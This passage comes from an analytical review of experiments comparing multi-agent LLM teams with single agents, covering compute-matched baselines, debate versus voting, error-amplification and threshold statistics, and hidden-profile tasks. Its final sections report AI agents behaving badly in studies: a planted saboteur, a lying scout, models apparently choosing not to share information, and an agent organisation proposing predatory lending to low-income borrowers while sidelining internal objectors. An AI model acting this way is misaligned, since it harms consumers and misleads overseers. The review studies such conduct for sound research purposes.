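$$\underbrace{+0.045}_{\text{debate vs one agent}} = \underbrace{+0.076}_{\text{five answers and a vote}} \; \underbrace{-\,0.031}_{\text{debate vs vote}}$$

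The average hides a lot of variation. About two thirds of the loss comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time before the debate and 76% after it. Without arithmetic, debate trails the vote by only about 1.2 points. It did better than the vote in six of the 14 combinations, equally well in one and worse in seven. So the results support the claim that debate adds little to a vote on such questions, but the evidence that it does damage comes mainly from arithmetic. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) gives reason for caution about generalising from either finding. It found that debate always reduced accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, but Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents did 2.7 points better there after debate than in the vote, and their Llama agents did 5.3 points worse.

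Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on a mathematical model in which each agent treats its neighbours' answers as evidence and shifts its beliefs towards them, whether they are right or wrong. An agent's belief in the correct answer then rises in some debates and falls in others, but on average it stays the same from round to round. Voting, by contrast, turns each agent's small tendency to be right into a larger one for the group. The model doesn't allow for agents recognising a good argument, which is the usual reason for expecting debate to work. To show how much that could matter, the researchers locked in each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and debate then easily beat the vote, but nobody can do this without knowing the answers.

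### What to count, and in which direction

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi generalises this kind of comparison in a framework called PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. It has researchers record six resources for both the team and its comparator:

- thinking tokens, which a model generates as reasoning before it answers
- total tokens, both read and written
- money
- time from start to finish
- the number of independent samples
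- calls to outside tools and checkers, such as a program that tests code

Researchers cannot match all six resources at once. For example, three agents that work side by side may finish sooner than one agent but cost more. Researchers therefore choose which resources to match before they see any results, measure the others where they can, and state which ones they did not measure. They also keep the six separate, because amounts in different units, such as seconds and dollars, cannot sensibly be added together.

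PACE then sorts comparators into four categories. In Category A, the comparator is a single pass by one agent. In Category B, it is several independent samples combined by a fixed rule, such as a vote, with no check that both sides used equal resources. In Category C, both sides work under the same limit on a named resource. Category D requires a curve showing how accuracy rises as independent agents use more resources, so that the team can be compared with the point on the curve that matches its own resource use. The letters do not rank the designs. A vote over 100 samples belongs to Category B, but it may be harder to beat than a Category C comparator that had the same number of steps as the team but far fewer tokens.

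Exact equality is often unnecessary, because a lopsided comparison can still settle a question if it is lopsided in the right direction:

| | Comparator used no more | Comparator used at least as much |
|---|---|---|
| Team did better | Undetermined: extra resources may explain it | The team has a gain over this comparator |
| Team did no better | No gain over what separate attempts can achieve | Undetermined: the team may have had too little |

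The vote in Choi and colleagues' experiment used answers that the debate had already paid for, so it cannot have used more of anything. In the eight combinations where debate did no better, this rules out a gain. The six where it did better remain undetermined, because a vote over more samples might have caught up. (Chance can produce small differences in either direction, so the researcher still needs an interval around each one.)

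The same logic applies to harm when more activity creates more chances for it. Suppose the connected new-hire team sends 40 emails per employee and leaks in 20% of runs, while the separated agents send 10 and leak in 10%. The extra emails could explain the extra leaks. If the separated agents also sent 40 emails and still leaked in only 10% of runs, the number of emails could not explain the difference. For a claim that the connected team is safe, that team should be the one sending more emails. If it sent 40 and leaked no more often than agents that sent 10, a critic could not object that it had fewer chances to leak.

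### How many samples a debate is worth

To claim that a debate helps, a researcher has to compare it with a vote that used at least as many tokens. PACE has a formula for the number of samples this takes. Suppose one independent sample costs *c* tokens for reading the question and *ℓ* tokens for writing the answer. In a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds, every agent reads the question and writes an answer in every round, which costs *KT*(*c* + *ℓ*) tokens. From the second round on, each agent also reads the *K* − 1 messages that the others wrote in the round before, which adds (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ*. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

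$$k = \frac{KT(c+\ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\ell}{c+\ell} = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

where *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes. For five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.5,

$$k = 5 \times 3 + 2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 15 + 20 = 35$$

So this debate uses as many tokens as 35 independent samples. A researcher who compares it with a vote over five samples, one per agent, gives the debate seven times as many tokens as the vote.

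The number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a debate depends on the design. If the question comes with a long document and the answers are short, so that *r* is 0.1, the same debate matches 19 samples. If every agent rereads all the messages from all earlier rounds, it matches about 53 at *r* = 0.5. Equal token counts also don't mean equal prices, because debaters mostly read, while independent samples involve more writing, which model providers usually charge more for. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the debate that matches 35 samples in tokens costs only as much as about 22.

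Logs are better than the formula when available. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a three-round debate among five copies of a small Llama model, which used about as many tokens as 22 samples. The debate answered 56.7% of 250 difficult exam questions correctly, while a vote over 16 samples got 58.1% with fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of the debate, which rules out a large benefit from debate but not a small one.

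### Equal budgets for thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and each team the same limit on thinking tokens per question, which a team had to divide among its members. The limits ranged from 100 to 10,000 tokens. They took questions that require combining several facts from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, using only the four-step questions from MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The five team designs included a debate and a chain in which a planner splits up the question and each worker passes its notes to the next.

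| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of agents | Most accurate team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

Averaged over all models and both collections, teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, where neither side had room for useful reasoning. At higher limits, Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was the best arrangement or statistically indistinguishable from it. Several team designs caught up at 10,000 tokens, but the chain did not.

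Tran and Kiela's explanation is that a message can only contain information its sender already had, so an agent that reads everything has at least as much information about the answer as one that reads a colleague's summary. This is a mathematical fact (the data processing inequality), but it assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads. Real models do not, so Tran and Kiela made reading harder by damaging the text given to Qwen3 in four ways, then compared one agent with the chain at a limit of 1,000 tokens. The chain did better when they blanked out 70% of the text or replaced 70% of it with random words. When they deleted text or added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent kept at least a small lead at the heaviest level. Of these four problems, an office agent is most likely to meet irrelevant but plausible text, so the tests give only limited support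 for using teams on messy material.

One weakness of the study is that the limits were maximums, and agents could stop early. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent used 200 to 300 and the chain used about 500. By PACE's directional rule, this strengthens the finding that the chain has no advantage, since the single agent used fewer tokens. The possibility of such a difference also weakens the few results in favour of teams. Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.8% on MuSiQue at the highest limit, compared with 42.8% for one agent, and additional thinking might account for the gap.

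### Team size, length and content

Adding agents usually also lengthens the conversation each one has to read, and models tend to handle long texts less well. If a team of eight does worse than a team of four, the cause may be the number of agents or the length of the conversation. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, separated the two by adding neutral filler so that the conversation had the same total length for every team size. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 61% for two agents to 73% for four, then fell to 65% for eight. They conclude that coordination overhead, not length, causes the decline.

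The control is a good idea, but the evidence from it is weak. The test used 17 questions per subject and three runs of each configuration, so the fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. Neutral filler may also be easier to ignore than seven other agents' messages about algebra. At most, the test shows that length alone does not explain the decline. It does not distinguish poor coordination from distraction by irrelevant or mistaken messages.

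A placebo message tests whether the content of agents' messages matters. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version, agents go through a normal debate, but the software replaces each message from another agent with one about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length in characters. If real messages do no better than placebos, the debate's benefit comes from something else, such as the chance to answer again.

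He tried this on 200 hidden-profile problems with four options, in which the facts known to all five agents favoured a wrong answer. The agents chose correctly 7.7% of the time when they voted without communicating and 18.2% after a real debate, which looks like a benefit of communication. But with placebo messages they reached 24.8%, about what they would get by guessing. One agent with all the facts got 92.5%. In exploratory logs, when all five agents held the same wrong answer, an agent abandoned it 4% of the time in a real debate and 63% of the time with placebo messages. Agreement apparently kept agents at the wrong answer, and comparing the debate only with the vote would have missed this. However, the placebo debates used 48% more tokens, and the placebos had some relevant content because the same four option names recurred in every problem.

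Taking more independent samples lowered accuracy here. A vote over 30 samples, which used nearly the same number of tokens as the debate, was correct 1% of the time. When all the voters see misleading evidence, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win, so outperforming that vote proves little. A researcher with this kind of task should include an agent that has all the facts in the comparison.

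For the new-hire team, a placebo could be a message of similar length about another employee's laptop. If leaks rise as much with these messages as with the real ones, the agents may be losing track of their instructions in a busy inbox, and a filter for medical details in internal messages would not help.

### Unequal scope

Two arrangements can have well-documented budgets and still do different jobs. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, the 45 coordinating agents found 266 with 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The coordinating agents therefore found about 9.9 per million tokens, roughly three times the separate agents' 3.2. But they could search anywhere in 15 software projects, while Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in certain core directories. About half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside those directories. Counting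 only the rest, while still dividing by all 27 million tokens, reduces the coordinating agents' rate to about 4.9 per million. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this basis, and because the separate agents found only 21 vulnerabilities, chance could account for much of the remaining gap.

The freedom to search anywhere came from the instructions, so Anthropic could have given it to the separate agents too. A fair test of coordination would run 45 agents with the same prompt, projects and tokens, but without the forum for exchanging messages. Those agents might well waste effort by searching the same places, since copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for their branch of the code. Comparing the two groups of 45 would show how much duplication the forum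 prevents.

### When an equal budget is the wrong test

A company may object that it does not care about equal budgets. A matched comparison tests what causes an improvement, but the company wants to know whether the improvement is worth the price. Suppose a team costs $2 more per new hire than the company's present single agent and reduces payroll errors from 4% of hires to 2%. If an error costs $300 to correct, the team saves an average of $6 per hire in corrections, so the company should prefer it.

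That objection is valid but incomplete, because the company should also ask what else $2 would buy. If one agent making repeated attempts would reduce errors to 1% for the same money, the team is a poor purchase. The matched comparison becomes irrelevant only if a single agent stops improving before it catches up, however much is spent on it. Regulators who want to estimate how much harm a new kind of team will do need to study it with the budget that companies will give it. To decide whether restricting communication between agents would reduce that harm, they need to compare the team with the same agents working without communication.

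Chen and colleagues present evidence that single agents can reach such a ceiling. They compare three kinds of debate between two models. In competitive debate, the models take opposite sides and try to persuade a judge. In consensus debate, they try to agree. In collaborative debate, which the researchers designed, they point out missing evidence, quote the source exactly and concede good points. With GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model, average scores over ten repetitions were 62.1 for competitive, 82.1 for consensus and 83.5 for collaborative debate, compared with 81.0 for the better model alone. In a separate test, repeated sampling from either model soon stopped helping. The collaborative pair beat both a vote over 14 samples that used the same number of tokens and a vote over 28 calls divided between the two models.

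This is a modest counterexample to the view that debate wins only by using more compute. The gain over the better model was 2.6 points (before rounding), the researchers designed the winning method themselves, and most of the evidence comes from one benchmark. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the weaker Mistral model, the collaborative pair scored 79.4, below the 81.0 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. The kind of debate mattered more than whether the models debated or worked alone, and it also affected their conduct. On a test of harmful requests with a limit of eight calls, attacks succeeded against two small models working separately 32% and 15% of the time. They succeeded 30% of the time when the same models debated competitively and 0.3% of the time when they collaborated.

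## Testing whether a team does worse work

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of this claim. Each of their 260 configurations combines one model, one benchmark and one of five arrangements. The simplest arrangement is a single agent. In an Independent team, three agents work separately and the software joins their outputs end to end. In a Centralized team, a coordinator gives subtasks to three agents and checks what they return. In a Decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds. A Hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets members message one another. All arrangements had the same prompts and tools, and about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

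The reported changes, from +80.8% to -70.0%, are relative to the single agent's score. The scores themselves are easier to compare:

| Benchmark | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team that debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (research on the web) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (running a computer by typed commands) | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
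| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |

Debating teams scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on three. The two large effects both came from a coordinator, which raised scores by 28 points in financial analysis and lowered them by 29 in planning. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench rows deserve less weight because they average scores that are each based on only 20 tasks. The 95% interval for a single model's score on either benchmark typically extends about 20 points in each direction.

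Records of the runs suggest why planning suffered. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A coordinated team gave the lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up a fixed budget. In financial analysis, a team could research several sources at once, while a single agent had to go through them in turn. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for every arrangement, so teams with prompts written for them might lose less performance than these did.

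### The 17-fold error figure

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while a coordinator limits the increase to 4.4-fold. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this as errors compounding up to 17 times faster than with a single agent. The figure cannot mean that teams of independent agents fail 17 times as often, though a reader could easily take it that way. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on the first four benchmarks, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.87 times as often.

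Kim and colleagues define two measures of error amplification. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}} = \frac{1 - 0.370}{1 - 0.466} \approx 1.18$$

Based on the published success rates, Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents. Teams with a coordinator succeeded 46.3% of the time and failed 1.01 times as often as single agents. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level values, which use the tokens in the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues state that the two measures differ in size, but their abstract gives only the larger numbers.

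Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with a 17-fold increase. Coordinated and debating teams made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and Independent teams made 4.6% more. Errors also could not have spread among Independent agents, because they never see one another's work.

The regression does not support the error figure either. A regression estimates how well each of several variables predicts success after allowing for the others. Across all 260 configurations, the coefficient for trace-level error amplification is 0.014, with a 95% interval from -0.047 to 0.074 (p = 0.658). Kim and colleagues also did not measure this variable separately in each configuration. They assigned one value to each arrangement, such as 17.2 for every Independent team and 4.4 for every coordinated team, whatever the model or benchmark, so the variable only identifies which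 arrangement a team used. The regression includes four more variables of this kind, among them the number of messages and the overlap between agents' work. Five arrangements provide only four independent contrasts, too few to estimate separate effects for five variables.

One related result, that error amplification does more damage where single agents already succeed often, did survive a stricter test (p = 0.030). Because of how the variable was built, this means only that some arrangements, especially Independent ones, lose more performance on tasks that a single agent handles well.

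### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' main practical rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer failures to fix, while coordination takes just as much effort. But single agents score almost the same on Finance-Agent and Terminal-Bench, well under 45%, and teams nearly doubled that score on Finance-Agent and fell short of it on Terminal-Bench.

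The 45% comes from the regression. It is the point at which the estimated benefit of adding agents cancels the estimated penalty for a high single-agent score:

$$P^{*} = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17$$

The threshold is measured in standard deviations above the average single-agent score and corresponds to a raw score of about 45%. The numerator used to calculate it is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from -0.074 to 0.155. That uncertainty alone would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

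Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the single-agent score remains significant (p = 0.004) after they allow for the clustering of configurations by benchmark. However, the coefficient on that score is positive, which means that teams score higher where single agents score higher, and nobody disputes this. The term that expresses saturation combines the single-agent score with the number of agents, and it is no longer significant under the same correction, as its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105.

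A direct check on the two software benchmarks gives better evidence for the rule, which was right for 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark (94%). The published scores reproduce this figure if "the team" means whichever of the four team designs scored best. Above the threshold, even the best team usually lost to the single agent, which strongly supports the rule. The evidence is weaker below the threshold. In three cases there, the best team beat the single agent by only one task out of 20, and if the team's score is the average of the four designs, the rule is right for 13 of the 16 pairings. Luck also favours the rule, because a single agent that happens to do well on 20 tasks moves above the threshold and makes its team look worse by comparison.

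The findings changed as the data grew. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks:

| | 180 configurations | 260 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained in held-out data | 51.3% | 37.3% |
| Single-agent score × number of agents | -0.408 (p < 0.001) | -0.236 (p = 0.004; 0.105 with clustering) |
| Efficiency × number of tools | -0.330 (p < 0.001) | -0.096 (p = 0.002; 0.205 with clustering) |
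| Error amplification × number of tools | -0.097 (p = 0.007) | 0.022 (p = 0.332) |

The first version used the last of these coefficients to argue that errors cause "catastrophic" failures in tasks with many tools. With two more benchmarks, the coefficient changed sign and was no longer statistically significant.

The final version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is more cautious. It calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The abstract no longer mentions the 17.2-fold figure, but it reports that the fitted model picks the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer language models on web research (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), the fitted model wrongly predicted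 that the Hybrid team would be best for all three. A coordinated or debating team did best, with 48% to 50%, compared with 34% to 45% for the single agents.

A company can use the 45% threshold as a reason to test a single agent before paying for a team, but a regulator who wrote it into a rule would be relying on a number that the data barely determine.

### Falling short of the best member

Kim and colleagues mostly built teams from copies of one model, so no member was much better than another. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams whose members differ. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds, with no assigned roles, and then voted. The researchers expressed the result as a shortfall against the best member:

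$$\text{relative shortfall} = \frac{\text{best member's score} - \text{team's score}}{\text{best member's score}}$$

If the best member answers 80% of questions correctly and the team 60%, the shortfall is 25%. On five benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, with 100 problems from each, shortfalls ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%.

A team can do worse than its expert member because it doesn't know who the expert is or because it knows and doesn't listen. Pappu and colleagues measured these two failures separately, using exercises that psychologists use on human groups. In one, Lost at Sea, agents rank 15 items by their value to people adrift after a yacht fire and are scored on how close they come to the US Coast Guard's ranking. The researchers gave one agent the Coast Guard's reasoning, then compared a team that didn't know which member had it, a team that did know, and the informed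 agent working alone. The difference between the two teams measures the failure to identify the expert, and the difference between the team that knew and the lone expert measures the failure to use the expert's knowledge.

Telling the team who the expert was helped only modestly, even with prompts optimised to encourage deference, so most of the loss came from not using the expertise. In the conversations, the other agents tended to compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and larger teams did this more. Earlier experiments found that human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is.

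On the five benchmarks, Pappu and colleagues define the expert separately for each problem, as the model that does best on it. Nobody could know in advance which model that will be. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. At least one of them is right on 84% of questions, so an expert chosen with hindsight scores 84%. A team that scores 70% does worse than this expert but better than either model alone. A company deciding whether to replace its best model with a team needs to know how the team compares with one model chosen beforehand.

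Compromise also seemed to protect teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage its team, performance hardly fell, apparently because the other agents diluted the saboteur's views as they had diluted an expert's. Making teams defer more to experts could therefore remove this protection, so anyone who tries it should repeat the sabotage test with the saboteur introduced as the expert.

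Anthropic ran a more direct test of the danger of trusting too much. An agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle detect the lies. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

### Facts that only one member holds

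The hidden-profile task tests for the opposite danger, that a group will ignore the one member who knows something important. In Anthropic's version, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which person to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups on most models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The Mythos 5 groups chose correctly 85% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points for variation between episodes, so chance does not explain the difference between models. However, the comparison is between two generations of one developer's models, so it is weak evidence of how the next model or another company's model will perform.

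Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile test compared the team with one agent that had all the facts, which scored close to 100%. That comparison suits a company that could give one agent everything but chose to split the information up. It doesn't suit a company that has to split it, for example because privacy rules keep the human-resources agent from showing a medical file to the finance agent. That company needs to know whether discussion beats a vote without discussion. In the test, the same discussion looked helpful when compared with a vote without discussion and very harmful when compared with one agent that had all the facts.

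### Building one program together

Groups that answer questions only have to agree at the end, but agents building software together have to coordinate throughout because one agent's change can break another's. In its game-building experiment, Anthropic put between 10 and 80 agents on a shared software project for 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic compared five models and three ways of organising the work: agents formed their own teams, received a list of teams to form, or took orders from an agent designated as chief executive.

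One measure of coordination was the share of proposed changes that reached the shared version of the game. The other was code sharing, roughly how much of the files an agent worked on had been written by others.

| Model | Proposed changes that reached the shared version | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few | Agents worked on the same files but their changes often conflicted |
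| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, as agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

For the two oldest models, the share of accepted changes fell steeply as the group grew from 10 to 80 agents. At 80 agents, the Opus 4.6 group proposed 980 changes but, like the Sonnet 4.6 group, completed few. The type of organisation made little difference.

The middle row shows why the first measure is not enough on its own. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had largely stopped working together, but by that measure they seem to have solved the coordination problem. Someone who evaluates the new-hire team by counting unresolved conflicts could make the same mistake, since IT and finance will have no conflicts if they never exchange anything.

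Neither measure captures the quality of the product. All the groups produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that was too fast or too slow for human players. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste, which a single agent would presumably share. The experiment compares models, group sizes and forms of organisation. It would also need to test a single agent with the same 12 hours, or the same total tokens, to show whether working as a group made the game worse.

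Researchers at Stanford University compared teams of AI coding agents with a single agent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the study's senior author, Diyi Yang, as saying that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work". This comparison helps people decide whether to give a programming job to one agent or divide it between two, but it doesn't show whether the loss comes from dividing the job or from what the agents say to each other. To find out, a researcher would add a pair that divides the job in the same way but exchanges no messages.

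*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) studies agents that each see only part of a situation and must work out how to communicate without a fixed protocol, as agents from different companies might have to. Pappu and colleagues summarise it as finding that collaborating models failed to outperform strong individual agents, which is evidence against a benefit but not yet evidence of harm.

### Unable to help or unwilling

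When a team fails because one agent did not pass on information, the remedy depends on why. An agent that doesn't know what to send needs clearer instructions, while one that withholds information needs a different incentive or different training. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports an experiment built to distinguish these cases.

Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. At the start, they hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can ask for pieces without penalty, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing by helping. Every agent is told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Because a task takes two rounds (one to collect the pieces and one to submit), ten agents with two tasks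 each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple script that always asks, sends and submits finished 204, which serves as the optimum.

Over five runs per model, groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the optimum, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Yadav and colleagues then had software handle one side of the exchange. In one condition, the software requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, and the model only decided whether to answer. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, and the model only had to ask and submit.

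| Model | Share of requests answered (no automation) | No automation | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60.1% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108.1% | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

(The last three columns give output as a share of the optimum. A response rate above 100% means that agents also sent pieces nobody had asked for.)

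The o3 groups did almost perfectly when software answered the requests, so o3 can work out what it needs and submit finished tasks. They did badly when all they had to do was respond, so o3's problem is sending what is requested. Gemini 2.5 Flash's problem is asking for what it needs or submitting finished tasks. Both models scored far below the optimum without automation, so that score alone would not have shown this difference.

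Yadav and colleagues describe the sending failures of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as failures of cooperation. For o3-mini this is doubtful. Without automation, it answered almost 95% of requests, which suggests it was willing to help. Its output collapsed only when software made the requests. The software asks every holder for every missing piece in every round, and the number of holders grows as copies spread, so the agents may have faced far more requests than they would have sent one another. An agent that loses track of these requests produces the same result as one that withholds. The automation therefore shows whether the failure is in requesting or sending, but not whether an agent that fails to send is unable or unwilling.

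Two other pieces of evidence help show whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate. Paying agents a small bonus for each truthful answer improved cooperation in the models that had sent too little, whereas explicit step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled to carry out the task. A bonus adds no new skill, so the improvement suggests that agents could have sent the information before. The bonus also draws attention to sending, so a reminder without a bonus would be a useful control. The researchers also examined 8,807 passages of private reasoning from 45 runs and concluded that the weakly performing models often chose not to help, but they warn that such passages may rationalise an action rather than explain it. A more direct test would vary the number of requests while keeping the incentives the same; if o3-mini answers ten requests but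 not a hundred, it is overloaded.

Yadav and colleagues conclude more broadly that capability does not predict cooperation, based on a correlation of 0.16 across eight models (p = 0.71). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about -0.6 to 0.8, so more capable models could be much better or much worse at cooperating. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini is solid, but it is only one pair. Because the comparator is an ideal script, o3's 17% shows how far the agents fell short of what was possible, not whether ten agents accomplish less together than they would alone.

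### Reading transcripts for causes

Experiments like these are expensive, and many organisations have only the records of runs that went wrong. Analysts usually code these records by reading the messages, reasoning and tool calls of each failed run and assigning the failure to one or more types on a fixed list. The best-known list, Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), groups its 14 types into specification problems, misalignment between agents, and checking problems.

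The readers must apply the labels consistently. Cohen's kappa measures this by comparing their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two readers label 100 failures as coordination or something else, and each uses both labels half the time. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 94, kappa is (0.94 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50) = 0.88, the value Kim and colleagues cite for MAST. This is very high by the usual standards, and it means trained readers use the list in the same way.

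When two readers give a failure the same label, their agreement doesn't show what caused it. For example, the finance agent might pay a new employee from the wrong date because the human-resources agent never sent the right one. Both readers may code this as information withheld by a colleague. If nobody had told the human-resources agent to send the date, the fault lies in the instructions. If a single agent would have misread the date in the employee's file just as often, working as a team made no difference to the outcome.

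A list drawn only from failed team runs cannot show whether a team does worse work than a single agent, however carefully readers classify the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new-hire team fails on 30 of 100 files and readers attribute 11 of those failures (37%, about the share in the MAST data) to coordination. Suppose also that a single agent fails on 40 of the same 100 files, mostly because it loses track of details. The team fails less often, even though some of its failures are of a type that an agent working alone cannot have.

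Kim and colleagues' data contain a real example of this. They coded errors in both single agents and teams, using four categories based on MAST. The rate of coordination failures was 1.8% in teams with a coordinator and 12.4% in Hybrid teams, and by definition zero in single agents. But single agents left out necessary context at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. Someone who read only the transcripts of those teams would have recorded the 1.8% of coordination failures and missed the larger drop in omitted context.

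Coding a team's failures is much more informative when there is a single agent to compare with. A researcher can give one agent the same files and a matched budget, remove anything from the records that shows which arrangement produced them, have readers code both sets, and report each type of failure as a share of all runs. To test a suspected cause, the researcher can restart a failed run many times from just before the mistake, with the message corrected in some restarts and unchanged in others. If payroll comes out right in 45 of 50 restarts with the corrected start date and in 20 of 50 without it, the message mattered. If it comes out right in 44 of 50 without the correction, the original failure was mostly bad luck, even if the transcript seemed to show that the message caused it.

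## Testing whether a team behaves worse than one agent

A team can do its job better than one agent and still cause more harm, because harmful methods sometimes work. For example, a bank can raise its profits by steering poor borrowers into repeated refinancing, and an agent that refuses to plan this looks less useful to the bank. Researchers therefore need to score performance and conduct separately. In the consulting tasks of Shen and colleagues' "AI organizations" experiment, organisations running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Averaging the two scores would have reduced the difference to about 0.03.

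A conduct score can also mislead on its own, because a team can avoid doing harm simply by getting nothing done. When the organisations ran on GPT-5-mini, agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so good conduct from such a team would be weak evidence of how a working team would behave.

### Twelve tasks that reward bad conduct

The researchers, from Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers), based each of ten consulting tasks on an enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one of those cases, Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. In the team version, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern email one another, and one of them writes the final proposal. The single agent receives the same request and a list of the roles, and has to imagine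 the discussion before it writes. In the other two tasks, agents write software that recommends news articles or decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In one run of the lending task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead, scoring 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed finding profitable customers in postcodes with low household incomes, and added a plan for documenting its business reasons in case regulators asked. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. In the emails, agents with broad roles raised objections, but agents with narrow jobs ignored the objections, and some then left the objectors out of later emails. This may be how organisations come to propose such plans.

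The scoring method accounts for part of the trade-off. Proposals lose business points for switching to a more ethical problem than the client's, and refusals get top marks for ethics, so every refusal lowers one score and raises the other. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the ethics gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Removing refusals can introduce another bias, because if single agents refuse the worst requests, the proposals they do write come from easier tasks. But the gap also appears within individual tasks. For painkiller sales, single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 5.16 for ethics and organisations averaged 3.42.

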